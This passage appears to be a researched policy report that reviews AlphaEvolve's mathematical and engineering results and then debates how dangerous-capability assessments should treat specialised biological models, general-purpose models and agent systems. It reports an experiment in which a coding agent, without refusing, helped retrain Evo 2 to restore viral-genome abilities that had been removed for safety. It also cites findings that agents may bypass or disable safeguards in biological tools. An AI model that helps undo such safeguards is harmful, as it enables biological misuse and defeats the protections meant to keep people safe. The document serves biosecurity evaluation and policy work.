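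The verifier had tested the construction on only a finite list of primes, so Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning. Deep Think derived a formula for the set's size and a proof, which AlphaProof then translated into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The four-dimensional construction turned out to be very close to one in a published paper, which they hadn't given AlphaEvolve but which may have been in Gemini's training data.

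### 4×4 matrices in 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers). Matrix multiplication accounts for much of the computation in AI and computer graphics, and mathematicians have looked for faster ways to do it since the 1960s.

For two 2×2 matrices, A and B, the schoolbook method takes eight multiplications, since each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Write *a*₁₂ for the entry in row 1, column 2 of A, and so on. The top-right entry of the result is *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. Strassen's method computes

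*P* = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and *Q* = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂

and adds them. The two *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ terms cancel, which leaves the right answer. So far this has saved nothing, because it took two multiplications. But the method uses *P* again for the bottom-right entry and *Q* again for the top-left. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out all seven products, five of which contribute to two entries each. The cost is some extra addition.

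One can multiply two 4×4 matrices by cutting each into four 2×2 blocks and treating the blocks as single entries. Strassen's formulas then require seven products of blocks. Each of these takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. Treating blocks as entries works because Strassen's formulas never swap the order of two factors, which would usually change the product when the factors are matrices.

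Novikov and colleagues report that finding a method with fewer than 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic had been an open problem for 56 years. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system built specifically for matrix multiplication, found a method with 47, but only for a two-element number system in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for complex numbers, and therefore for real ones.

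AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by evolving a standard numerical optimiser into one that is better at finding multiplication schemes. This took 15 successive edits. The verifier ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and the share of runs that reached it. That share can show progress even while the smallest number stays the same. The verifier also rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number so it could check the scheme exactly. Anyone can repeat that check independently with algebra.

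Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 reduces the count by only 2%, but the reduction compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns have six levels of blocks, and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the new method needs 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. This count leaves out the additions, which also take time.

Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for matrices of ordinary numbers. Those methods rely on swapping the order of factors, so they don't work on blocks. Dumas and colleagues add, also in a footnote, that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve. Google's claim to have been first is therefore less secure than its claim that the method works.

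Other researchers have since improved the method. AlphaEvolve's version uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. In June 2025, a month after the announcement, Dumas and colleagues published an equivalent method that needs only fractions. They applied a known kind of symmetry to AlphaEvolve's scheme, which changes the coefficients but keeps the number of multiplications at 48. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduces the numerical error further.

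Altogether, AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. These are some of its results:

| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 times 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 times 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 times 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4 times 4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 times 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 times 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

The 14 improvements are not all independent. A 4×8 matrix is two 4×4 matrices side by side, so the count of 96 multiplications follows directly from the 4×4 result. Matrix multiplication is still AlphaEvolve's strongest case of beating the best published result, because specialists had worked on the problem for decades, both by hand and with purpose-built software.

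### Savings in Google's data centres and chips

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. The figures that follow are the company's own measurements.

The first application was scheduling, which means deciding which machine in a data centre should run each new job. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more work even if its processors are idle, so a bad schedule wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve evolved a function that ranks the available machines. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

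−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

Suppose a job would use half of one machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory. That machine scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On another machine, the job would use 90% of the free processor capacity but only 10% of the free memory, for a score of about −10.1. The job goes to the first machine, because on the second it would leave a lot of memory free but little processor capacity to use it with.

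The verifier was a simulator that used past records of Google's workloads. Novikov and colleagues report that the function also outperformed the existing one on newer data that AlphaEvolve had not used, and that it recovers on average 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's machines. The function only ranks machines that the scheduler has already determined can run the job, so a poor ranking can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine that can't run it.

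Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel (a small, heavily used program) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing the matrices into pieces. With it, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's experts had designed, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Novikov and colleagues write that this kind of work used to take engineers several months and now takes days. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it used to take weeks.

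AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by 32% in one configuration. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's next AI chip, although tools the company used later in the design process independently found the same saving.

The training kernel comes closest to a comparison with specialists, since Google's experts developed the old rule. But the comparison is with one product, on which those experts had spent an unknown amount of effort, and nobody gave a group of engineers the same task under the same conditions. The change from months or weeks to days is better evidence that AlphaEvolve can match specialists faster. The chip result isn't evidence that AlphaEvolve outperforms specialists or that it matches them faster.

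### The trial on 67 problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and report that it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. Many of the gains were tiny. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. On the *kissing number* problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous best.

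The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who had suggested most of these problems, then joined Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind in a larger trial. They tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some solved and some open. Most involve finding the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity. They reported every problem they tried, including the failures and those they attempted only briefly.

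According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. That improvement rate of about a third doesn't apply to mathematics as a whole, because the mathematicians mostly chose problems they could turn into a score.

The 23 improvements beat the best published results, but Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the trial's results in a few months. He and his colleagues, who were not experts in many of these areas, got comparable results with AlphaEvolve in a day or two. If his estimate is right, the trial is mainly evidence that AlphaEvolve can match specialists in much less time. It can't show that AlphaEvolve beats a typical specialist, because the trial didn't have specialists attempt the same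 problems.

The human contribution was also large in some cases. On a problem related to Kakeya sets, AlphaEvolve at first found only constructions well short of the best in the literature. The mathematicians then told it that a better size was possible, but not how to achieve it. Its constructions improved immediately and eventually reached that size. On another version of the problem, it produced a promising but very complicated construction. The mathematicians simplified this into a better one, which set a new record and led to a separate paper by Tao.

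Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians also used AlphaEvolve to look for permutations, or orderings of a list, with large values of a quantity called the d-invariant. After running overnight, it had produced a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the length of the list was a power of 2. When the group worked out why, they discovered that these permutations formed high-dimensional cubes, a pattern mathematicians had overlooked for 50 years. AlphaEvolve supplied the example, but its score did not measure cubes, and the mathematicians had to recognise them.

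### Checks from outside Google

Some researchers reserved judgement when Google announced AlphaEvolve. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American, in *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, that she would remain sceptical until a broader community had tested such systems. The mathematician Simon Frieder wanted to wait for an open-source version.

Several groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. This suggests that the method works without Google's private software, although the comparison isn't controlled because it relies on Google's published figures and the two systems may have used different amounts of computing. Outsiders can also check the constructions behind AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, but only Google can measure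 the savings in its data centres.

### Results from 2026

Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) lists many more applications. In mathematics, the system improved lower bounds for the travelling salesman problem and for Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network can get before some pattern becomes unavoidable. Inside Google, it reduced the extra data that the Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. It also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data, which had previously taken people months.

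AlphaEvolve has also improved programs in science and engineering. Its changes to DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It helped another model find workable solutions to a problem in running electricity grids in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. It also suggested circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor that had a tenth of the error of earlier ones. Commercial customers report gains too. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the logistics company FM Logistic found routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones.

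These figures are hard to interpret because the progress report gives little detail about the baselines. A rise from 14% to 88% may mean that the new version is excellent or that the old one was poor. The commercial results compare AlphaEvolve with whatever each customer was using before. They show that it can improve working software in many industries, sometimes much faster than engineers would, but not that it outperforms the best specialists there.

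### Why AlphaEvolve still counts as narrow

In the same progress report, Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a "versatile, general-purpose system". The physicist Mario Krenn made a similar point to Scientific American in 2025, contrasting AlphaEvolve with AlphaFold, a model built only to predict protein structures. In the same article, Frieder expected AlphaEvolve to apply only to a "narrow slice" of tasks, those that people can turn into problems to solve with code.

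AlphaEvolve uses a general-purpose model and can work in many subjects, but in each one it only edits a program to raise a score. In the genomics example, it changed the code of a model that corrects sequencing errors, but it didn't plan an experiment or interpret a genome. The program a run produces is even narrower. For example, the scheduling function that Google installed in its data centres can only rank machines using four input numbers.

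AlphaEvolve needs an automatic verifier, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, which rules out much of the natural sciences. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity, but the researchers have not optimised it to rely on such grades.

Someone also has to choose the problem and decide what counts as a good answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours per problem on average. This may be partly because they tried dozens of problems and, by their account, got better at prompting, and partly because many of their problems came with an obvious quantity to maximise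 or minimise.

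## Three views of what a threshold assessment should examine

Anyone who wants to know whether AlphaEvolve could do something dangerous must first decide whether to test the language model inside it, the complete loop, or the programs the loop produces.

Some researchers want separate threshold assessments for specialised models. Others think evaluators should test general-purpose models, because a serious attack takes many different skills. A third group wants evaluators to test the model together with its search procedure, its tools and the computing it may use. Some writers give arguments for more than one of these views.

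Most of this debate is about biology. A *biological AI model* is a model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Many writers prefer the broader term "biological tools", which also covers, for example, software that runs laboratory experiments. Like AlphaGeometry, biological AI models are narrow because of their training.

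### Separate assessments for specialised models

Chat assistants can explain to novices what specialists already know, whereas biological AI models are of little use to novices but might help specialists make something new. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Centre for the Governance of AI, August 2024), John Halstead argues that some of these biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible, although most present limited risks. A test of how much a model helps novices would miss that danger.

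Halstead also argues that policies designed for chat assistants fit biological tools badly. Many of those policies apply only above a certain amount of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute predicts the abilities of language models well, but biological tools differ so much that one trained with little compute may be more dangerous than one trained with far more. Voluntary commitments are also harder to sustain for biological tools, because a handful of companies make the leading chat assistants, while research groups in many countries make biological tools. These groups usually publish their tools for anyone to download, which lets users remove any safeguards.

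Design tools are also hard to test. Tests of chat assistants for biological risk mostly check whether they reveal dangerous information that experts already know, but testers of a design tool may need to find out whether it can produce a new dangerous design. Halstead points out that judging such a design could mean making and studying a deadly new virus. He therefore wants governments to first review the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities, keep the results confidential, and use them to decide which tools need closer study. He also wants DNA synthesis companies to screen every order.

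*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to a single model. ESM3 works with three kinds of information about a protein: the sequence of its building blocks, its three-dimensional shape and its biological function. A user supplies part of this information, and the model fills in the rest. For example, a user could specify a function and ask for a protein that performs it. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The two larger versions are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety.

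Qureshi and colleagues compare ESM3's abilities with a seven-step "biorisk chain" that begins with the intention to attack and ends with the release of a pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four steps easier. They also cite Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, who used a mathematical model to argue that making several steps easier raises the chance of a successful attack even if no tool covers the whole chain.

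A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an attacker must complete seven independent steps and has a 50% chance at each. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128. If a tool raises the chance at four of the steps to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.8⁴ × 0.5³, or about 1 in 20. The attacker is now more than six times as likely to succeed, even though the tool didn't help with the other three steps.

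The result looks less alarming if one of those other steps is nearly impossible. If the chance of getting through that step is 1 in 1,000, the same tool raises the overall chance of success from 1 in 64,000 to about 1 in 9,800. The relative increase is the same, but the attack remains very unlikely. Much of the disagreement about biological AI models is about how hard the steps they don't affect are.

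Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their chain compresses getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step. Their ratings are subjective judgements based on ESM3's documentation, not measurements. The paper therefore gives a plausible reason to assess ESM3, but no estimate of how much danger it adds. Qureshi and colleagues want ESM3's developer to have the same duties to assess and reduce risk that the EU's AI Act places on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They conclude that the Act doesn't appear to impose those duties on ESM3's developer at present.

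An assessment of a model like ESM3 would also need new methods. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that tests designed for language models don't work on biological ones. An evaluator can give a chat assistant a list of questions about laboratory work, but a genome model continues DNA sequences and can't answer them. To assess the biosecurity risks of Evo 2, a large genome model, evaluators adapted an existing benchmark that measures how well models predict the effects of changes to proteins.

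Pannu and colleagues want developers to test biological AI models before release and to decide in advance which results would trigger which safeguards. The tests should look for abilities, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and not be tied to a list of known pathogens. They should start with abilities that could lead to a pandemic. Because testing a dangerous design in a laboratory could cause an accident, the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which measure the ability on something safer. Pannu and colleagues add that learning that most models have none of these abilities would be very informative.

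Such tests are still rare. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological models for safety before release. But Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (GovAI, April 2026) that developers ran such tests for fewer than 2.5% of releases. The tested models included ESM3 and Evo 2.

Some outside assessment does exist. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research organisation RAND have published a Global Risk Index for biological tools. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how language models should refuse dangerous requests, the index considers a tool's capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity. This is close to Halstead's proposal because the index can be used to sort tools before deciding which to test more closely.

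### The case for testing general-purpose models

The case for concentrating on general-purpose models is largely implicit in how AI companies write their thresholds. Several of the best arguments for this focus come from people who also want specialised models assessed.

One argument is that a biological attack requires many kinds of work. In its 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test whether a model can generate or assess ideas for a threat, help acquire materials and equipment, help design or release a weapon, and carry out biological research by itself. Developers should consider these abilities together, because they may reinforce one another. A protein model might help with design, but it can't plan a purchase or explain why an experiment failed. Someone who holds the second view could conclude from this that specialised models can go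 untested, though the Forum doesn't.

Company thresholds are often written for a model that can talk to its user. Amazon's threshold, as the Forum recorded it in May 2025, referred to "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Protein models do not give instruction. The higher thresholds that some companies have set are less clearly limited to conversational models. Microsoft's and OpenAI's included helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and experts are the people best able to use a specialised model.

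Halstead himself writes that novices are unlikely to use biological tools successfully, because they would need both scientific knowledge and programming skill. He thinks a general-purpose system could eventually overcome this barrier by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results in plain language. If so, tests of general-purpose models would cover the most likely way for large numbers of people to gain access to specialised ones.

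The European Commission gives a similar reason for linking generality to language. In guidelines that Qureshi and colleagues quote, it writes that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 also stores a great deal of knowledge and can do many tasks, although all of them involve proteins.

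Researchers also disagree about whether biological tools add to the danger. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and others argued in 2025 that these tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk. They also noted that few robust models of biological risk exist, which makes any assessment difficult.

Assessments can also hinder science. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. If Halstead is right, most such tools are probably harmless. Many also come from small teams. Righetti and colleagues mention Boltz-1, an open-source model that three graduate students built in four months and that matches the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 at predicting molecular structures.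 An assessment that a large AI company could easily carry out might be a serious burden for a team like that.

Supporters of separate assessments can answer that they don't want to test everything. Pannu and colleagues recommend using "a scalpel rather than an ax", and Halstead's literature reviews would require little from most developers. But someone still has to identify the few dangerous tools, and this is urgent because many of them are open-source. In the analysis cited by the review article, researchers examined 57 leading tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

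Specialised models may also lose their lead. General-purpose models have already surpassed AlphaProof's silver-medal score at the IMO. If they usually catch up within months, a company that tests only general-purpose models will learn of a dangerous ability soon after it first appears in a specialised one, but if they take years, the company may find out far too late.

### Narrow tools as the safer path

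Some people go further and argue that developers should build narrow systems because they are safer than general ones. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) attributes the most acute risks to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Autonomy* is the ability to carry out long or complex tasks in the real world with little human oversight. *Generality* is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones the system wasn't specifically trained for. *Intelligence*, in his sense, means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

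Aguirre argues for narrow systems because their range of abilities is predictable. A chess program may play moves nobody could have predicted, but it will only play chess. With a general-purpose model, even the range of abilities may surprise its developers. He gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of a system that is "capable but narrow and very controllable".

He proposes that the rules become stricter as a system combines more of the three properties:

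| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Depends on risk and use, possibly an approved safety case |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus features such as a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |

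A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Aguirre would also ban any model that exceeds a computing limit, whichever row it belongs to, until countries agreed to raise the limit. Developers of narrow systems could avoid the strictest legal liability by showing that their systems are narrow.

Aguirre counts AlphaFold as strong in intelligence but not in generality. AlphaFold also has little autonomy by his definition, so it would fall in the second row. AlphaProof would probably fall there too. AlphaEvolve is harder to place because its language model is general, even though its harness limits what the model does.

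Much of Aguirre's essay is about people losing control of AI, while Qureshi and colleagues are concerned with people misusing it. A narrow tool that always does what its user wants poses little danger of loss of control, but its reliability makes misuse easier. Aguirre recognises this and wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful tools. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but isn't inherently dangerous in the way a pet tiger is. He adds in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and takes no actions by itself.

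Aguirre's essay therefore supports preferring narrow systems, but not exempting the most hazardous ones from testing. He also warns that a system may not stay narrow, because greatly improving one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

### Testing the whole system

People who want to test whole systems think the choice between specialised and general-purpose models is becoming outdated. According to Righetti and colleagues, biosecurity researchers used to divide the risks between language models, which "raise the floor" by helping novices, and biological AI models, which "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something worse. *Agents*, language models that can write code, use software and complete long tasks, may do both. They can operate a biological model for a novice and help an expert test far more designs than before.

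An agent might also modify a biological model or build a new one. Righetti and colleagues tested whether an agent could modify Evo 2, whose developers had tried to make it safer by excluding from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Earlier researchers had shown that further training on such data could partly restore the missing abilities. For the test, Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated that work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The project took one weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused.

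The experiment was small. The retrained model predicted the viral sequences in its new training data clearly better than before. It also did somewhat better on sequences it hadn't seen, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). The result shows that an agent can help someone undo a safeguard of this kind. It doesn't measure how much easier the agent makes the job, because the experiment had no control group working without an agent and Lukosiute could use training code that another team had since published. Righetti and colleagues say that other public models outperform the retrained one at certain tasks relevant to misuse, so they think the risk from it is low.

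The result still illustrates why testing each part separately can mislead. Testing Evo 2 as released would measure it with the safeguard in place. Asking Claude only biology questions would not reveal that it could help remove the safeguard. Righetti and colleagues report that most leading companies test whether their models provide dangerous information or help people use biological AI models. They found no sign that companies systematically test whether agents can modify or build such models, and want those tests added.

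The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief published on 31 July 2026, makes a similar case on behalf of the industry. Its premise is that agents and biological tools may together have capabilities that evaluators would not readily notice by testing either alone. An agent could lower the barriers for novices by choosing tools, preparing their inputs and interpreting their results, without advancing biology. It could also help experts do more by coordinating several tools and repeatedly improving a design.

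The Forum wants evaluators to test agents and tools together. They should examine how well an agent chooses tools, carries out long sequences of steps and improves its results over repeated attempts. They should also test whether it can reconstruct a restricted tool from published papers or restore abilities that a tool's developers removed for safety.

The brief recommends a similar approach to safeguards. It cites recent experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable protections built into a biological tool. Developers may therefore need safeguards in the model, the harness, the tool and the computers that run them. They also need to monitor agents differently from chat assistants, because signs of misuse may be spread across many pieces of code and tool calls, none of which looks suspicious alone.

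This matters because the Forum's members include the companies that build the leading agents, and its brief from the previous year focused on how an AI model could help people with little scientific training. But the new brief describes its concerns as preliminary and presents no experiments of its own. It also covers only risks from agents and tools used together. If a trained biologist runs ESM3 without an agent, the danger that worries Qureshi and colleagues remains, and an assessment limited to such combinations would miss it.

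Evaluators have begun to run such tests. RAND assessed how well seven leading agents chose suitable biological tools, then studied how the agents worked with two tools, ESM3 and EVEscape. The Forum's summary of this work is that agents can already do the initial tasks of choosing and operating tools. RAND describes its study as an assessment of the early stages, so the results don't show that agents can complete an entire project.

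*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on practical biological tasks that can be done on a computer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports in its summary of the results, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, that the comparison group was biologists with PhDs and at least two years of coding experience. The agents consistently matched or beat these biologists on well-documented technical procedures. Results were mixed on tasks that required biological creativity, and the agents could not automate the whole process.

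These results also give some support to the second view, since the agents are general-purpose models. The disagreement is about whether a company should test such a model by asking it questions about biology or by giving it software and seeing what it accomplishes. Supporters of whole-system testing think only the test with software comes close to measuring what a user could do.

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, extends the idea to the people and laboratories around an agent. It argues that agents are increasingly good at planning and at working with robots and software, but still struggle with hands-on laboratory work and unexpected problems. A well-funded group with an automated laboratory could therefore gain a great deal from an agent that would be nearly useless to someone working alone. On this argument, a test result means little unless the evaluator also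 specifies who would use the system and with what equipment.

If results from mathematics are a guide, a threshold assessment should also examine the computing budget. AlphaProof solved many more olympiad problems with a large budget than with a small one. Researchers who build and compare theorem provers make no claim about safety policy, so applying their results to dangerous tasks is an inference. It may fail where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

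Aguirre also proposes taking the budget into account, although he is mainly concerned with general-purpose systems. Besides limiting training compute, he would limit how fast a system can compute while it runs, initially to 10²⁰ operations per second. He would count all the computation that contributes to an answer, including any done by other models.

A practical difficulty with whole-system testing is the number of possible systems. Pairing each of RAND's seven agents with each of the 57 leading tools from the review article's analysis would take 399 tests. If each agent could use two tools together, there would be 11,172 combinations, before the evaluator varied the budget. Evaluators would have to choose a few combinations, and a user could later assemble an untested one. The Forum accepts that no single organisation can manage these risks, and that companies building agents can't monitor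 every biological tool.

### Where the views part

The three views depend on different answers to four questions: in what order AI systems acquire skills, how long specialised systems stay ahead of general-purpose ones, how much search improves a model's performance, and which dangerous tasks have an automatic verifier.

Precursor tasks work as a warning only if systems master them before the dangerous task. It is reasonable to expect this of a general-purpose model that improves at many things together, but a specialised model might learn the dangerous skill without ever learning the easier ones. The more often that happens, the stronger the case for separate assessments.

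A long lead for specialised systems would also favour assessing them separately, since tests of general-purpose models would reveal the danger too late. A short lead would make it more reasonable to concentrate on general-purpose models, but even a few months might matter if the specialised model were free to download.

The effect of search is most relevant to whole-system testing. If a search procedure and a verifier add only a little to what a model can do, evaluators can test the model with ordinary tools and allow a margin for error. If they add a great deal, evaluators who test the model alone may learn little about what a determined user could achieve with it.

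That effect depends on whether a verifier exists. Software can check a mathematical proof in seconds, but Pannu and colleagues note that researchers currently have to make and test a new protein or genetic sequence to find out whether it works. A system that must wait for laboratory experiments can't make thousands of attempts in an afternoon. Other dangerous tasks may be much easier to check, so the lessons from AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve may apply to some dangerous tasks but not others.

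All three views depend on what existing laws and company policies actually cover. Separate assessments for specialised models would fill a gap only if current rules leave those models out. Concentrating on general-purpose models makes sense only if companies are required to test them or reliably do so by choice. Testing whole systems would change current practice only where assessments ignore the tools and computing power that users can add.

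## Whether hard narrow skills arrive before easier ones

An evaluator who relies on a precursor task reasons roughly as follows:

1. A system can't do the dangerous task unless it can do the easier one.
2. If the system could do the easier task, the test would show it.
3. The system failed the test.
4. So it can't do the dangerous task.

The argument is valid, so any error must come from a premise. Weak elicitation undermines the premise that the test would reveal the easier skill. Narrow systems also undermine the premise that the dangerous task requires that skill, since a system may learn the hard skill without learning the easier one.

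Pistillo and Stix ask that each precursor be a causal step towards the dangerous capability. Evaluators often know only that the two skills have appeared together so far. Someone who can design a new enzyme can almost always pass a school biology exam, but that is because of how people are educated, not because passing the exam is part of designing an enzyme.

A statistical link between failing an easy test and lacking a dangerous skill can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 100 general-purpose models fail the easy test, and only one of those 50 has the dangerous skill. A model that fails then has a 2% chance of having the skill. Now add ten narrow systems that have the skill and fail the test. Among all the systems that fail, the chance rises to 11 in 60, or about 18%, even though the general-purpose models haven't changed.

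The method also needs a gap between the two skills, sometimes called a "safety buffer". Barnett and Thiergart note that the first safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed this buffer. A developer can deal with a short gap by testing more often, but more frequent testing won't help if the dangerous skill arrives without the expected precursor.

### AlphaGeometry on a general test

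The first AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, but it would have scored close to zero on a general test of reading comprehension, arithmetic word problems and everyday facts, because it accepts only problems written in its own geometric language. Even within geometry, that language has no inequalities, so it can't express the fact that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, which a schoolchild can see from a drawing.

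AlphaGeometry's language model learned only from machine-generated theorems, so it lacks basic skills, such as reading and counting, that an IMO contestant learns long before learning to prove theorems. The system also lacks some of the advanced techniques that people use on the same problems. Trinh and colleagues found that it proves theorems with a much lower-level toolkit, making a long series of elementary deductions where a contestant might use complex numbers.

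### The order within mathematics

The precursor argument is stronger when the easier task comes from the same subject. AlphaGeometry solved 83% of the IMO problems and 98.7% of a broader set of 231 geometry problems, which includes textbook exercises and regional olympiad problems.

Programs that write proofs in Lean show the same order. Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaProof with other provers on problems from school competitions, past IMOs and the undergraduate Putnam competition:

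| System | School competitions | Past IMOs | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best listed prover from before July 2024 | 43.4% | – | – |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes per problem | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 500 TPU-days per problem | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The school results are not strictly comparable, because AlphaProof's score comes from a corrected version of the test. But the gaps are large, and every system with more than one score did best on the school problems.

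*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, extends the sequence from school and undergraduate problems to some research problems. By 2026, specialised provers were close to solving all the undergraduate Putnam problems used to test them. But when the researchers first tried AlphaProof and two other systems on 100 open problems, with modest budgets, the systems solved none. The project has since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved, three of them because someone found an older solution in the literature.

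This order would have helped Google DeepMind more than anyone outside the company. AlphaProof's scores on all three kinds of problem rose steadily during its main training phase, so its developers could anticipate the hard results. Outsiders could rely only on published results. Before July 2024, the best prover on Hubert and colleagues' list had solved fewer than half of the school problems. Outsiders next learned that AlphaProof had solved the hardest problem at that year's IMO.

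Harder skills can also arrive before easier ones across branches of mathematics. With its largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of past IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics. At the 2024 IMO it solved Problem 6, an algebra problem, but missed both combinatorics problems, which contestants found easier. An evaluator who had used combinatorics as the precursor skill would have badly underestimated AlphaProof's ability in algebra and number theory.

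Difficulty for people is also a poor guide to how hard a single problem is for a machine. Trinh and colleagues compared the length of AlphaGeometry's proofs with contestants' average scores. The three problems that contestants found hardest also needed the longest proofs, but among problems on which contestants averaged more than half marks, proof length and average score were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). Proof length is only a rough measure of difficulty for a machine, but these results give no sign that the same problems were easy for AlphaGeometry and for people.

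Proving theorems is also only one of a mathematician's skills. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, point out that research includes choosing questions and forming definitions and conjectures. A person who can prove research-level theorems has usually learned to do some of this too, whereas a prover is given the statements to prove.

### Correlated skills in general-purpose models

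General-purpose models have much more even abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

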